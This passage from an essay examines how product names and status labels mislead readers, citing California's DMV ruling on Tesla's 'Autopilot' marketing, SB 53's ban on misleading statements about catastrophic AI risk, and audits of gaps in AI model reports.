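Most people will never read a study or a model report, so a product's name has more influence on what they expect. Tesla, for example, sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", although the driver had to supervise the car. For years it also labelled Full Self-Driving "Beta". The name suggested that the car could drive itself and the label suggested that the software was unfinished, but neither made clear that drivers had to keep watching the road.

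By November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was pursuing a case that threatened Tesla's licences as a car maker and dealer. An administrative law judge heard the case in 2025. On 16 December the DMV adopted the judge's proposed decision, which concluded that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

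The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV first gave the company time to change its marketing. Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) gives the period as 90 days, and Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* gives it as 60. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that the driver must supervise, and it avoided the suspension.

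According to Electrek (2026), a news site critical of Tesla's marketing, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the branding for years. A long delay may be a reason to treat Tesla leniently, but it does not make the names clearer to car buyers.

The ruling was about Tesla's marketing and did not measure how many drivers misunderstood the names or how they drove as a result. It covered the names, not the word "Beta", so it is good evidence that a product name can overstate what software does, but weaker evidence about status labels.

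Tesla now uses the word "supervised" for Full Self-Driving, the Associated Press reports. The old label, "beta", described the product's stage of development, while "supervised" describes what the driver should do. AI developers' labels are closer to "beta". A software company can infer from "preview" that a model may change or disappear, but the label gives a nurse no instruction to check the model's advice on a dose.

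### Officials and SB 53's ban on misleading statements

Officials use some of the same evidence. The EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", and the Oxford Internet Institute warns that unsound benchmarks may mislead regulators about how capable or safe a system is. Only 16% of the studies in a review of benchmark research used statistical methods to compare models. An official who relied on the others could mistake a chance difference between models for a real one, even if the tests were recent.

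Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, handled early evidence more carefully in his March speech *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026). He cited an experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time needed for professional writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The main text of the speech does not give the ChatGPT version or the experiment's date, so someone could apply these figures to the current product. But Lane called the evidence "early" and "suggestive", and said its significance for the wider economy was uncertain.

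A regulator may also have to decide what to do when a developer's report stops being true. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to make such a statement about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban does not apply if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless belief is not enough.

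Suppose a developer reports in January that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon. In June, outside researchers find a better way to prompt the same model, and it gives that help. Going by the Act's wording, the developer probably doesn't breach it by leaving the January report on its website. The ban covers *making* a statement, and the exception depends on whether the statement "was reasonable" when the developer made it. The discovery did not modify the model, so it did not trigger a new report either. A large developer might still have to reassess the model if its own framework requires it.

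The European duty to keep technical documentation up to date is stricter, but the public does not see that documentation, so a reader of the January report might still not learn that it was out of date.

The developer would be in a much weaker position if it repeated the January claim in July, for instance on a product page, while knowing about the new evidence. That would be a new statement, and the developer could hardly call it reasonable. An undated web page that nobody has revised is a harder case. The developer could argue that it made the statement only once, when it put the page online. The Attorney General could reply that the company is still making the claim if it presents the page as current. A court might accept either argument, so clearly dating the report would protect both the developer and its readers.

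A partial document can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out a result that would have changed the reader's view of the risk. For example, a summary would probably be misleading if the developer reported that an early snapshot failed a weapons test but omitted that the final snapshot passed. Missing results are harder to judge when the developer never ran the test, because it has no result to conceal.

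The ban extends beyond published reports. It could cover a reply to a journalist or watchdog, such as Google's answer about the evaluations behind Gemini 3 Deep Think, if the reply concerned catastrophic risk and was materially misleading. The good-faith exception could also protect a developer that interprets an unclear rule in its own favour, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, if the interpretation was reasonable.

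SB 53 would not cover most of the mistakes described above. A company that kept advertising an outdated mathematics score would not be making a statement about catastrophic risk, and neither would one that used "preview" for a model its customers thought was safe. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty for breaking the ban. The Act also does not let California suspend a developer's licence, the power that gave the DMV leverage over Tesla.

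### Which mistakes the evidence supports

The evidence is much stronger for some of these mistakes than for others.

| Mistake | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Taking a family name for one model | Shown in research papers, many of which name only a family; even auditors had to guess the version |
| Taking an old score for a current limit | Shown in the posts about METR's study, and likely wherever abstracts generalise to "AI" |
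| Taking a status label for a safety rating | Plausible; the Tesla ruling concerned product names |
| Taking length for thoroughness | Plausible; audits show what documents omit, not what readers assume |

A reader could reasonably mistake a status label for a safety rating, because in everyday language "experimental" suggests danger and "generally available" suggests that a product has passed its tests. Google's labels describe stability, so a customer who waited for general availability might get a more stable model that is no safer.

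Readers may also mistake a long document for a thorough one, because noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there. Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, audited 159 papers in leading journals on medical uses of language models. Almost 97% gave the version of the model, but 49% gave the exact prompt and about 6% stated whether the model had access to the web. A doctor who sees the version named in a detailed methods section might assume that the researchers had recorded everything else that mattered. But web access could change the result, because a model that can search may look up an answer it would otherwise get wrong.

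Readers can misread model reports in the same way. Reed and colleagues found the weakness in OpenAI's virology result for o3 by comparing it with SecureBio's own tests. A journalist or legislator with only an afternoon to read the report would be less likely to make that comparison.
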